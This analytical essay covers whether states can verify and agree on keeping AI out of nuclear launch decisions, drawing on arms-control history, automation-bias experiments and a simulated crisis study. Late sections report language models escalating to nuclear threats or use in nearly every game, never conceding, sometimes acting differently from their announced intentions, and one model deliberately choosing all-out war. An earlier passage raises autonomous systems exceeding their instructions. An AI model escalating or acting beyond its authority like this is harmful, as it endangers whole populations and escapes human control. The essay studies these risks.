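Russian inspectors trying to confirm that no American computer could order a nuclear launch would first have to find every relevant computer in a command system made up of some 250 separate systems. They would then have to confirm that the program they examined was the one in use. Cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the program, could help, but only if the inspectors trusted the hardware that calculated them. If the program contained a trained model, it might be impossible to work out what it would do. Even if the inspectors managed all this, the Americans could install different software after they left.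 The inspection would also show Russia the layout of the American command system and probably some of its weaknesses.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, Chinese experts think AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear infrastructure and increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Jiang (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that China and the United States trust each other very little on cybersecurity, and that attackers could compromise nuclear command systems through satellites or ground stations.

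The Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* describes an interview in which the political scientist Sheena Greitens questioned Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. She asked whether promises to keep humans in the loop were credible or merely tactical, since it was "really hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command and control".

Perry World House considers the obstacles to agreements on emerging technology real but often overstated. Armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, which gives negotiators more time than the pace of new models suggests. Companies' standards and testing methods are partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programs. This would help states agree on how to test a model, but testing can't show whether the model is connected to a missile.

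### Separating the launch system

Some safeguards rely on hardware, which is easier to inspect than software. A state could keep its launch equipment physically separate from any computer that can generate a launch order, so that a person has to carry the order between them or turn a key. This comes close to guaranteeing that a computer can't launch weapons on its own, because reversing it would take new wiring as well as new software.

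An inspector who saw a launch crew turn keys by hand could not rule out another way to launch the missiles. In 1985, for example, the Soviet Perimeter system could launch missiles by radio without their crews. Separating a system from outside networks doesn't fully protect its owner against intruders either. The Stuxnet worm reached computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

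A state could go further and store its warheads several miles from its missiles. No computer could launch the warheads until they were moved to the missiles, and a rival would have some chance of noticing the trucks that moved them. This would probably reassure a rival more than any other safeguard considered here. But a state that fears a surprise attack, and so has the most reason to automate, would also be the least willing to accept the delay before it could launch.

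One-way data links are a more modest form of separation. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot travel back. A warning network could send data through such a link to a trained model, which could send nothing back through it. An inspector could examine the link without reading any software, but could not show that the computer running the model had no other connections. The launch system also has to receive orders, so a one-way link cannot isolate it completely. Nor does the link block false data travelling in the permitted direction, and an officer could still believe a false warning from the model.

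Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes technical talks about automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a firebreak might reject any launch message without a code that only a person could supply. A rival would find a software firebreak as hard to verify as the rest of the system. Talks could still be useful, since a state that wants to prevent its own accidents would have strong reason to copy a good design.

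Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check that they follow best practice. A government might let its own country's auditors see code that it would never show a foreign inspector. These auditors could help with the problem Sagan identified, that armed forces do not act on their state's reasons for caution. But a rival would probably find their conclusions less convincing, since it couldn't check how independent they were.

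### Agreeing on what counts as human control

The states would also need to know what they had promised. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a discussion whose participants noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions without agreeing on what that control meant in practice. The participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in nuclear command.

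American and Chinese experts have worked on this problem in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019. As Brookings (2025) recounts, they found early on that they lacked shared definitions of important AI terms, so each team wrote a glossary to show the other exactly what it meant. The American glossary is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

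A shared definition of human control can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even though it can't show what software a state has installed. One state might sincerely count an officer's power to object to a launch as human control, while its rival counts it as automation. In the fourth case of the model, the rival would automate in response, and the first state would think the rival had broken the agreement.

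Scharre and Lamberth find that simple rules work better than ambiguous ones, and give "no gas" as an example. "No computer may order a nuclear launch" is nearly as simple, but it leaves room for disagreement. It would forbid a fully automatic retaliation system but probably allow Perimeter with its crew, since the officers in the bunker made the final decision. Governments would have to decide whether they wanted the rule to allow such a system.

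### The American and Chinese proposals of September 2026

Two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang, made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang proposed explicit red lines to stop AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

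Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The target country might then be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang's red line against autonomous launch would be as hard to verify as any other promise about software. A cyberattack at least gives the victim something to investigate, although the evidence may not show who ordered it or whether anyone did. Sisson's rule would still make clear who was responsible, because an owner whose machine attacked without human authorisation would have broken the rule and could not blame the machine.

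Limits on attacks against command systems also reduce *b*, since a government that trusts its communications to survive has less use for automatic retaliation. But Sisson's rule would still let a person order an attack on those systems, so it would reduce only the fear of an accidental attack. Governments build a dead hand mainly because they fear a deliberate attack.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. A government whose AI had done something unexpected could call to say that it had not intended or approved the action, or that it was still investigating. This explanation would prove little by itself, because a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same thing. The rival would have more reason to believe the caller if it also helped stop the attack.

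Calls during a crisis also help only if the other side answers. In the Reuters report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would, noting that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She thinks they will not want to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which could take days. They would have only about half an hour if the incident were a missile launch.

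The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and make communication easier.

In the model, a hotline could even weaken restraint, because it reduces *c* as well as *d* by making accidents less likely to lead to war. If *b* were 4 and *c* fell from 6 to 3, restraint would no longer be self-enforcing. The effect is probably small for nuclear launches, since a launched missile can't be recalled. It could be larger for automated cyber defences, where a quick explanation might well prevent retaliation.

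Neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals when Reuters reported them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is more than the next phase of talks can reasonably deliver. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests an easier start, with the two countries holding technical discussions, for example to rank the risks of military AI as Sisson had proposed, while also working towards red lines both recognise.

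Governments could make some progress without waiting for an agreement. Kimball urges them to move away from plans that call for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would make a fast launch machine less useful to them. They could also invest in submarines and more robust communications, or stop deploying weapons that seem designed to kill a rival's leaders. A rival can observe some of these changes without inspecting any software. If the changes reduced *b* from 8 to below 6 for both states, and it stayed there whatever the other state did, neither would need to know what software the other was running.

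## How states treated earlier weapons they could not control

Weapons could escape their owners' control long before AI existed. Sea mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, poison gas blew back over the troops who released it, and germs could infect the country that bred them. If rivals tend to restrain themselves when neither can control a weapon, they should have shown some restraint with mines, gas and germs.

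Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They conclude that a limit works when states want it and are able to keep it. Whether they want it depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and danger to the political order or to stability in a crisis. Their ability to keep the limit depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can follow it in practice, whether each side can check on the other, and how many states have to agree.

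Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on its military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the states that have them keep them, while most states have given up using chemical weapons. Chemical weapons have some military value, because the threat of gas makes an enemy fight in masks, which hamper breathing and aim. But for most states, that advantage doesn't outweigh the suffering the weapons cause and the fear that the enemy would respond with chemical weapons too.

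Loss of control affects both sides of the balance between a weapon's horror and its usefulness, though Scharre and Lamberth don't list it as a separate factor, and neither do Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose work they build on. A weapon that can't be controlled is more likely to kill civilians or start a war by accident, which makes it more horrible, and more likely to hit its owner, which makes it less useful. A state that gives up such a weapon may have feared it or may just have had no use for it. The most informative cases are therefore those in which states kept a weapon they valued and restricted only the part they could not control.

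### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

Navies first used sea mines extensively in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904–05. Storms and badly designed moorings set some adrift, and these sank neutral merchant ships in the Yellow Sea, as Merrill recounts in *Sea Mines, The Submarines’ Adversary and Weapon*. The Paris chamber of commerce complained. In October 1906 the American secretary of state replied to the French chargé d’affaires that his government was inclined to favour an agreement on mines liable to drift away (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires*, 1906).

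At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Britain proposed to abolish floating mines and restrict anchored ones. *The Peace Conference* (The Press, 1907) reported that China supported the proposal and said mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors. Rising naval powers objected because they wanted mines for blockades and for slowing pursuers. The Spectator (1914) recalled, after war had broken out, that the German delegate had argued that international regulations could not prescribe the operations of war.

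The conference compromised on a convention that, in the U.S. State Department's published text, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they disarm themselves within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The one-hour limit disarmed unanchored mines at about the point where they stopped being useful. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014) explains that the hour gave a fleeing warship time to escape, and that disarming the mines afterwards protected innocent ships.

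The convention had large gaps. It banned mining an enemy's ports with the "sole object" of stopping trade, so a government could avoid the ban by claiming another purpose. A navy that stopped watching a minefield had to warn shipping only when "military exigencies" allowed. States whose mines could not yet disarm themselves promised to convert them as soon as possible, but had no deadline. The convention gave no one the right to carry out inspections, and it applied only if every state in the war had joined it.

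Russia never joined the 1907 *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, so on a strict reading the convention bound nobody in the First World War. Germany and France both exempted themselves from the ban on mining ports solely to stop trade, but made no reservation to the one-hour rule. Only Siam and the Dominican Republic reserved on that rule, though the Ottoman Empire said it could not promise improvements to its mines that were not yet generally known. Germany and France apparently wanted to be free to attack trade, but had little use for mines that kept drifting after the enemy had gone.

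### Mines at war, 1914–18

Goldrick writes in *Anti-access for Sea Control* that Germany laid mines in the open North Sea on the day war with Britain began, and that they sank a British cruiser the next day. The Hague convention required mines to become harmless after a certain number of hours, and on 23 August 1914 the British press bureau passed on an Admiralty complaint that German mines on the trade routes did not. *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), which reprints the statement, adds that Italy, then neutral, protested to Austria when floating mines destroyed Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. These governments evidently thought the rule had some force, or at least that it was worth accusing others of breaking it.

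The Admiralty also announced that Britain had laid no mines so far. When Britain did begin laying them, its mines were so poor that it could hardly have guaranteed that they would stay in place. Several exploded almost as soon as they entered the water. Others, laid in the English Channel, dragged several miles within a few days, as those responsible for their design had fully expected. Goldrick judges that neither the limit on attacking trade nor the rule about mines that broke loose proved realistic.

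Mines were too useful to give up. Merrill puts the total number of mines at more than 300,000, which sank or damaged more than 950 ships. But stray mines caused trouble for the side that had laid them. British mines that broke their wires showed the Germans where the minefields were. The Ottomans salvaged Russian mines floating in the Bosporus and laid them again to help defend the Dardanelles, where mines sank three Allied battleships in March 1915.

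The British eventually fitted mines in their offensive fields with soluble plugs, which were supposed to dissolve after 38 days and let the mines sink so that their own ships could use the area again. The plugs were unreliable, and the navy feared that at least one of its minelayers had struck an old mine. This was self-enforcing restraint of a sort, since the British would have wanted the plugs whatever Germany did. It led them to build better mines, but they kept laying them by the thousand.

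Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, considers that both world wars amply showed how insufficient the 1907 rules were. The rules have still lasted longer than many better-drafted agreements. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, reviewed the military manuals of several naval powers and found that these states either extend the rules to newer kinds of mine or avoid the question, and that none denies that the rules apply. He suggests that the same principles could cover a sea drone left near an enemy coast with AI programmed to recognise warships, so its owner would have to remove it after the war. Engineers have also developed mines that a navy can switch off and on again with coded sound signals, which keeps most of the benefit with much less of the danger. Even so, anchored mines of uncertain ownership have come adrift in the Black Sea since 2022.

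### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, US President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether and promised to destroy the stockpile. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations. On its face, this is the clearest case of a major power renouncing a weapon because it could not be sure of controlling it.

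On the same day, he promised never to use chemical weapons first and asked the Senate to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but he kept the weapons for retaliation. Wind can also carry gas off target, but gas disperses, while an infection can keep spreading. His decisions are therefore consistent with the view that he treated the two kinds of weapons differently because biological weapons were harder to control. However, most of the agents the United States had turned into biological weapons, such as anthrax and tularaemia, do not spread readily from person to person, which weakens that explanation.

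Nixon also had reasons that had nothing to do with epidemics. Under existing doctrine, the American stockpile was meant to deter a biological attack and to answer one in kind, but a president with nuclear weapons could deter and retaliate without it. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, remembered him saying so. Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, writes that Nixon was privately convinced that the weapons had little military use, and describes the announcement as a way to appease public opinion during the Vietnam War. That is a columnist's judgement, but other accounts also point to mixed motives. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the programmes, which started the process that ended them. A military that depended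 on these weapons would probably not have let him do this. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ban was simple and covered a whole class of weapon, and Scharre and Lamberth count both features in a treaty's favour. But the convention had no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

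The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that was disguised as a civilian drug enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The programme continued for more than a decade after the accident, even though the state had lost control of a weapon and killed its own citizens.

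Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped making germ weapons. They could not see American restraint, so it did not reassure them. Even when defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet programme from 1989 onwards, the United States did not start making germ weapons again. It behaved like the state in the payoff model that loses by adopting the weapon whatever its rival does. The Soviet Union made the opposite decision about the same germs, so the difficulty of controlling them cannot by itself explain the American choice.

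### Locks on warheads

Unlike biological weapons, which may have been dispensable, nuclear weapons were widely considered essential. By 1960 the United States had stationed large numbers of them in Europe, some on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year were alarmed to find that a single American sentry might be all that prevented a foreign pilot from using a nuclear bomb. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, the code locks described earlier, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

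The United States then told the Soviet Union about the locks. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that Soviet leaders would adopt something similar. Disclosing a military secret this way was unusual, but it made sense because American cities would be safer if no Soviet officer could fire a missile on his own initiative. McNaughton could explain the principle of a lock without revealing the design, so he avoided the usual risk that openness shows a rival where to attack.

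The Soviet Union developed codes that stopped lower ranks from launching missiles, and Perimeter worked partly by releasing those codes. The American speech probably had no influence on this, since Soviet leaders had good reasons of their own to distrust officers with nuclear weapons.

The American armed forces were reluctant to use the locks because a lost code could stop an ordered launch. The navy kept them off its submarine missiles for decades. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks on its land-based Minuteman missiles and then set every code to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this. Britain never fitted the locks to its submarine missiles, and until 1998 its air-dropped bombs relied on a simple key. All these services wanted to be sure of firing when ordered and trusted their own crews, whereas the locks spread fastest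 where leaders had the least trust in the people around the weapons.

### The agreement on accidental war

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is probably the closest precedent for a promise to keep uncontrolled mechanisms out of a launch. Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to try to disarm or destroy the weapon. They agreed to report unidentified objects on their warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war. They also agreed to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other side.

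The agreement dealt directly with accidents and involved only two states, so it was easy to keep by some of Scharre and Lamberth's criteria. It also required little of either side. Each was to make whatever improvements to its safeguards it "deems necessary", there were no inspections, and each government decided for itself whether an incident was dangerous enough to report. Neither side gave up a weapon or any way of using one. The agreement shows that bitter rivals can recognise a common interest in preventing an unwanted launch and write it down during an arms race, but it is little evidence of what they would sacrifice for that interest.

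India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement on nuclear accidents in 2007. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India publicly admitted the mistake only two days later. The agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, so India may not have broken it. But India was evidently in no hurry to admit that it had lost control of a missile, and two days would have been far too long if the missile had been nuclear.

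### Submarines and the bombing of cities

Captains could control their submarines, but the attempt to limit submarine warfare still failed. Under the rules in force in 1914, before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard. Following these rules took away most of the submarine's value as a weapon. According to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Germany at first tried to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship and had very little room for passengers.

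Germany dropped the limits on submarine warfare, and its submarines became what Osborne's *Naval Warfare* (2014) calls a "grave threat to the Allies". Merrill puts shipping losses in April 1917 at 900,000 tons. States restated the limits in treaties of 1930 and 1936. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, although it had gone to war in 1917 largely because Germany had done the same.

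Limits on bombing cities also failed. The 1907 rule protected only "undefended" cities, a term that meant little because defences against bombers proved weaker than the drafters had foreseen. Germany and Britain still avoided bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's restraint to fear of retaliation. That restraint lasted until August 1940, when German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side held back after that.

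The bombing of London is the only case here in which a loss of control directly destroyed an agreement to hold back. Neither government had decided to end it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules a state can break by accident are harder to keep, and this affects how governments should word a promise about AI. A state could easily break a broad promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions without knowing it, through trained software in a distant intelligence system. A promise not to give a computer launch authority would be much harder to break by accident.

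### Dangerous or merely useless

The table compares the cases. "Verification" here means whatever a rival could use to tell whether the other side was keeping the limit.

| Case | What escaped control | Military value | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting mines | The mine, once adrift | High for mines, low for a stray one | None, apart from stray mines that turned up | Often broken in 1914–18, but still a recognised rule |
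| Biological weapons | The infection | Low for the United States, higher in Soviet eyes | None | One side stopped and the other cheated |
| Nuclear warheads without locks | The people holding them | Very high for warheads, some for leaving them unlocked | None | Both superpowers added locks |
| Accidental launch, 1971 | Potentially any weapon or warning system | The agreement gave up nothing of value | Each side's own reports | Signed, with few demands |
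| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Nothing | Very high | Easy, since the ships sank | Failed in both world wars |
| Bombing of cities | Crews who lost their way | High, as air forces saw it | Easy | Failed after an accident |

Restraint collapsed in the cases where violations were easiest to verify. Everyone knew when a submarine had sunk a liner or a bomber had hit a city, but that did not keep states restrained for long. The locks on nuclear warheads spread even though neither superpower could inspect the other's warheads. Six cases can't prove much, and they were not chosen at random, but they suggest that being able to check on a rival matters less than how badly each side wants the weapon.

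The sceptical explanation fits cases of outright renunciation fairly well. The United States gave up biological weapons when it had little use for them, while the Soviet Union, which thought they might be useful, kept them despite a fatal leak. The history of poison gas also fits this explanation. At Loos in September 1915, British gas drifted back over British troops. Armies responded by putting more of their gas into shells, which burst at a distance, and kept using gas until the end of the war.

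But uselessness can't explain the locks on nuclear warheads. These were the most valuable weapons either superpower had, and both accepted some risk that a launch order would fail in order to reduce the risk of a launch that nobody had ordered. Uselessness also can't fully explain the one-hour rule, which Germany accepted while insisting on its freedom to mine enemy ports. In both cases, fear of losing control led states to add a control to a weapon they had no intention of giving up, which is a much smaller step than renouncing it.

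Requiring a person to approve every launch is a control of this kind. A state that adopts it can keep its missiles and its trained warning software. Lamberth and Scharre also note that banning something may be easier before armed forces come to rely on it, as when states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. As far as outsiders know, no state relies on a computer that can order a nuclear launch by itself.

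A dead hand, a machine built to retaliate after its owners are dead, is a harder case than a drifting mine. A mine does its job in the first hour and is only a danger after that, so the drafters of 1907 could use a time limit to separate the benefit from the risk. A dead hand is valuable only when nobody can control it, so a rule that switched it off at any point would make it useless. No state in these earlier cases gave up a weapon it needed in exactly the circumstances that made it uncontrollable. The Soviet marshal who rejected a crewless Perimeter came closest, but he may have rejected it only because he had another way to retaliate.

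## AI that advises but does not decide

Most of the AI that armed forces want for nuclear command is decision support, which would never launch anything itself. Such tools formally pass the tests of control, but a leader with eight minutes to decide and no other source of information may end up following their advice.

The argument for restraint is weaker for AI that only advises, because its third premise, that the risk outweighs the benefit, is much harder to defend. Software that filters radar tracks saves its operators work as soon as it is installed, whereas a machine that launches weapons would be useful only in a nuclear war. The software's mistakes are dangerous only if people accept them, and a government can assume that its officers won't. In the payoff model used earlier, the benefit *b* probably exceeds the accident risk *c* for most of these tools, in which case a state would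 adopt them whatever its rival did.

Commands also adopt AI in small steps. Suppose a command introduces a filter for routine events, then a program that merges data from different sensors, then one that drafts the commander's briefing, and finally one that drafts options. If each raises the risk of a mistaken launch by 20 per cent, together they roughly double it (1.2⁴ is about 2.1), though no single increase looks dramatic. Whoever approves the fourth program will probably compare it with the system as it stood after the third, rather than with the system in use ten years earlier.

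The loss of control is hard to notice because the software is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

This effect could cancel out an upgrade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program is wrong in 1 assessment in 1,000 and officers catch nine out of ten mistakes, so 1 in 10,000 gets through. An upgrade halves the program's mistakes, but officers have come to trust it and catch only half of the rest, so 1 in 4,000 gets through.

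### From a score to a signature

The following case is also invented. A state's satellites detect what might be a dozen missiles, half an hour from their targets.

1. After two minutes, a trained warning model gives the event a score of 0.96. Duty officers see the score but not the faint heat signals behind it.
2. After four minutes, a language model condenses the incoming reports into half a page for the president. No radar has detected anything, because it is too early for the radars to see the missiles. The summary ends with "radar confirmation pending", which is accurate but reads like a formality.
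3. After six minutes, a planning program ranks three responses by how many of the state's own weapons would survive. Launching the silo-based missiles comes first and waiting comes last.
4. After eight minutes, the president chooses the first option and confirms the order with a code.

The president held launch authority throughout, and nobody broke a rule. But if engineers trained the model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, a score of 0.96 means that signals like this one were 24 times as common among the attacks as among the harmless events. In a week when only 1 in 1,000 suspicious events is an attack, the chance that this one is real is about 2 per cent, rather than the 96 per cent that the score seems to suggest.

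The summary and the ranking both started from the score, so their agreement with it adds no evidence, and the chance of an attack is still 2 per cent. A president who mistook the three outputs for independent evidence, each 24 times as likely if an attack were under way as if it were not, would put the chance at 93 per cent.

The planning program's measure of success also largely determined the outcome. If the program counts only surviving weapons, waiting always looks bad, because it means losing missiles in their silos. Waiting would look much better if the program also counted the cities a state saves by not responding to a false alarm. An engineer may have picked the measure years earlier without thinking of it as nuclear policy.

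To judge how much the software decided, one can ask whether the president would have acted differently given the same facts but different output. If the president would have waited had the list been arranged differently, the software had a large share in the decision. Nobody could tell this from the signed order, perhaps not even the president.

Real leaders might be harder to influence. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, describes two tabletop exercises with experts from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both data analysis and early warning. They were more likely to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants seemed more willing to trust it in general.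 Saltini gives no numbers, and people at a workshop on the risks of AI may have been unusually wary. If the pattern holds, the greater danger is that AI will remove the doubts of a leader who already favours a strike, rather than persuade a cautious one to launch it.

### Testing future officers with bad advice

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also ran an experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They repeated the design of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which two of them had tested members of the public in nine countries. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in that earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

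Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, the researchers counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias.

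Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent of 1,592. These totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. They interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine that deserves trust. The figure is doubtful because they say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials is about what they would get by counting every easy round with AI advice. If they counted all those rounds, a cadet who kept an answer that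 the AI had just confirmed would count as having rejected its advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is true. A nuclear warning system would presumably also be described as extensively tested, although nobody could have tested it against a real attack.

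The experiment's results on training are encouraging, but they are a weak guide to how people would respond to a nuclear alarm. The cadets were not serving officers, and they were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. They could also look at the aircraft themselves, which a president could not do with missiles. The design could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

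### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Resisting bad advice matters less if the advice is usually good. Su and colleagues point out that data on nuclear crises is scarce, which pushes developers towards large language models because these learn from vast amounts of text. They also note doubts about how well such models would advise under pressure. Two studies from 2024 had already found that the models tended to escalate in simpler war games.

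*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation, run at King's College London, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models were shown only the descriptions.

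Payne counted any action numbered 450 or above as tactical nuclear use. By that measure, 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) involved nuclear use. But action 850 is a threat against major cities and action 950 is a final warning, so a model could be counted as using nuclear weapons without firing any. Payne mentions three strategic threats that no nuclear use had preceded, which suggests that the true share may be somewhat lower.

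King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage differently, to refer to threats. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) likewise gives it as the share of games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling. In Payne's results, at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent.

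The table's second and third columns count each model's appearances, including games against itself. The last two leave those games out.

| Model | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
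| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The accidents were part of the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 chose tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the program replaced both with all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

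The rules explain much of this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won, so making a concession moved a side closer to losing. In one scenario, the players were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game rewarded aggression and that the models still stopped short of nuclear attacks on population centres in over 95 per cent of games. That figure is right if one leaves out the accidents, because Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

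The scoring doesn't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour as easily. The median of its highest actions was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some with much higher stakes, so Payne can't be sure the deadline itself caused the change. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

### Playing a leader and advising one

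In Payne's games, each model played a leader trying to beat a rival. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and cunning, with a high tolerance for risk. An AI adviser would have different instructions, and a human leader could question or ignore its advice. No human took part in the games, so they cannot show how often a language model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government, let alone how often the government would agree.

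The models' predictions are more relevant to advice, because a leader would want to know what the rival was about to do. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the rival's move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. But in 6 to 11 per cent of predictions, depending on the model, the rival's action was at least 200 points higher than predicted. A difference of 200 points is roughly the gap between all-out conventional war and a direct nuclear threat.

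Some of these misses came at the worst moment. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. An adviser that predicts routine moves well but misses the surprise attack would earn the kind of trust that makes automation bias dangerous. Still, these models were predicting one another, and they might predict a human leader better or worse.

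Deadlines might also affect an AI's advice. An officer who mentions that the president has ten minutes might get a more aggressive recommendation than one who leaves this out, and neither would know that the wording had made the difference. Testing a model without time pressure would not reveal the problem.

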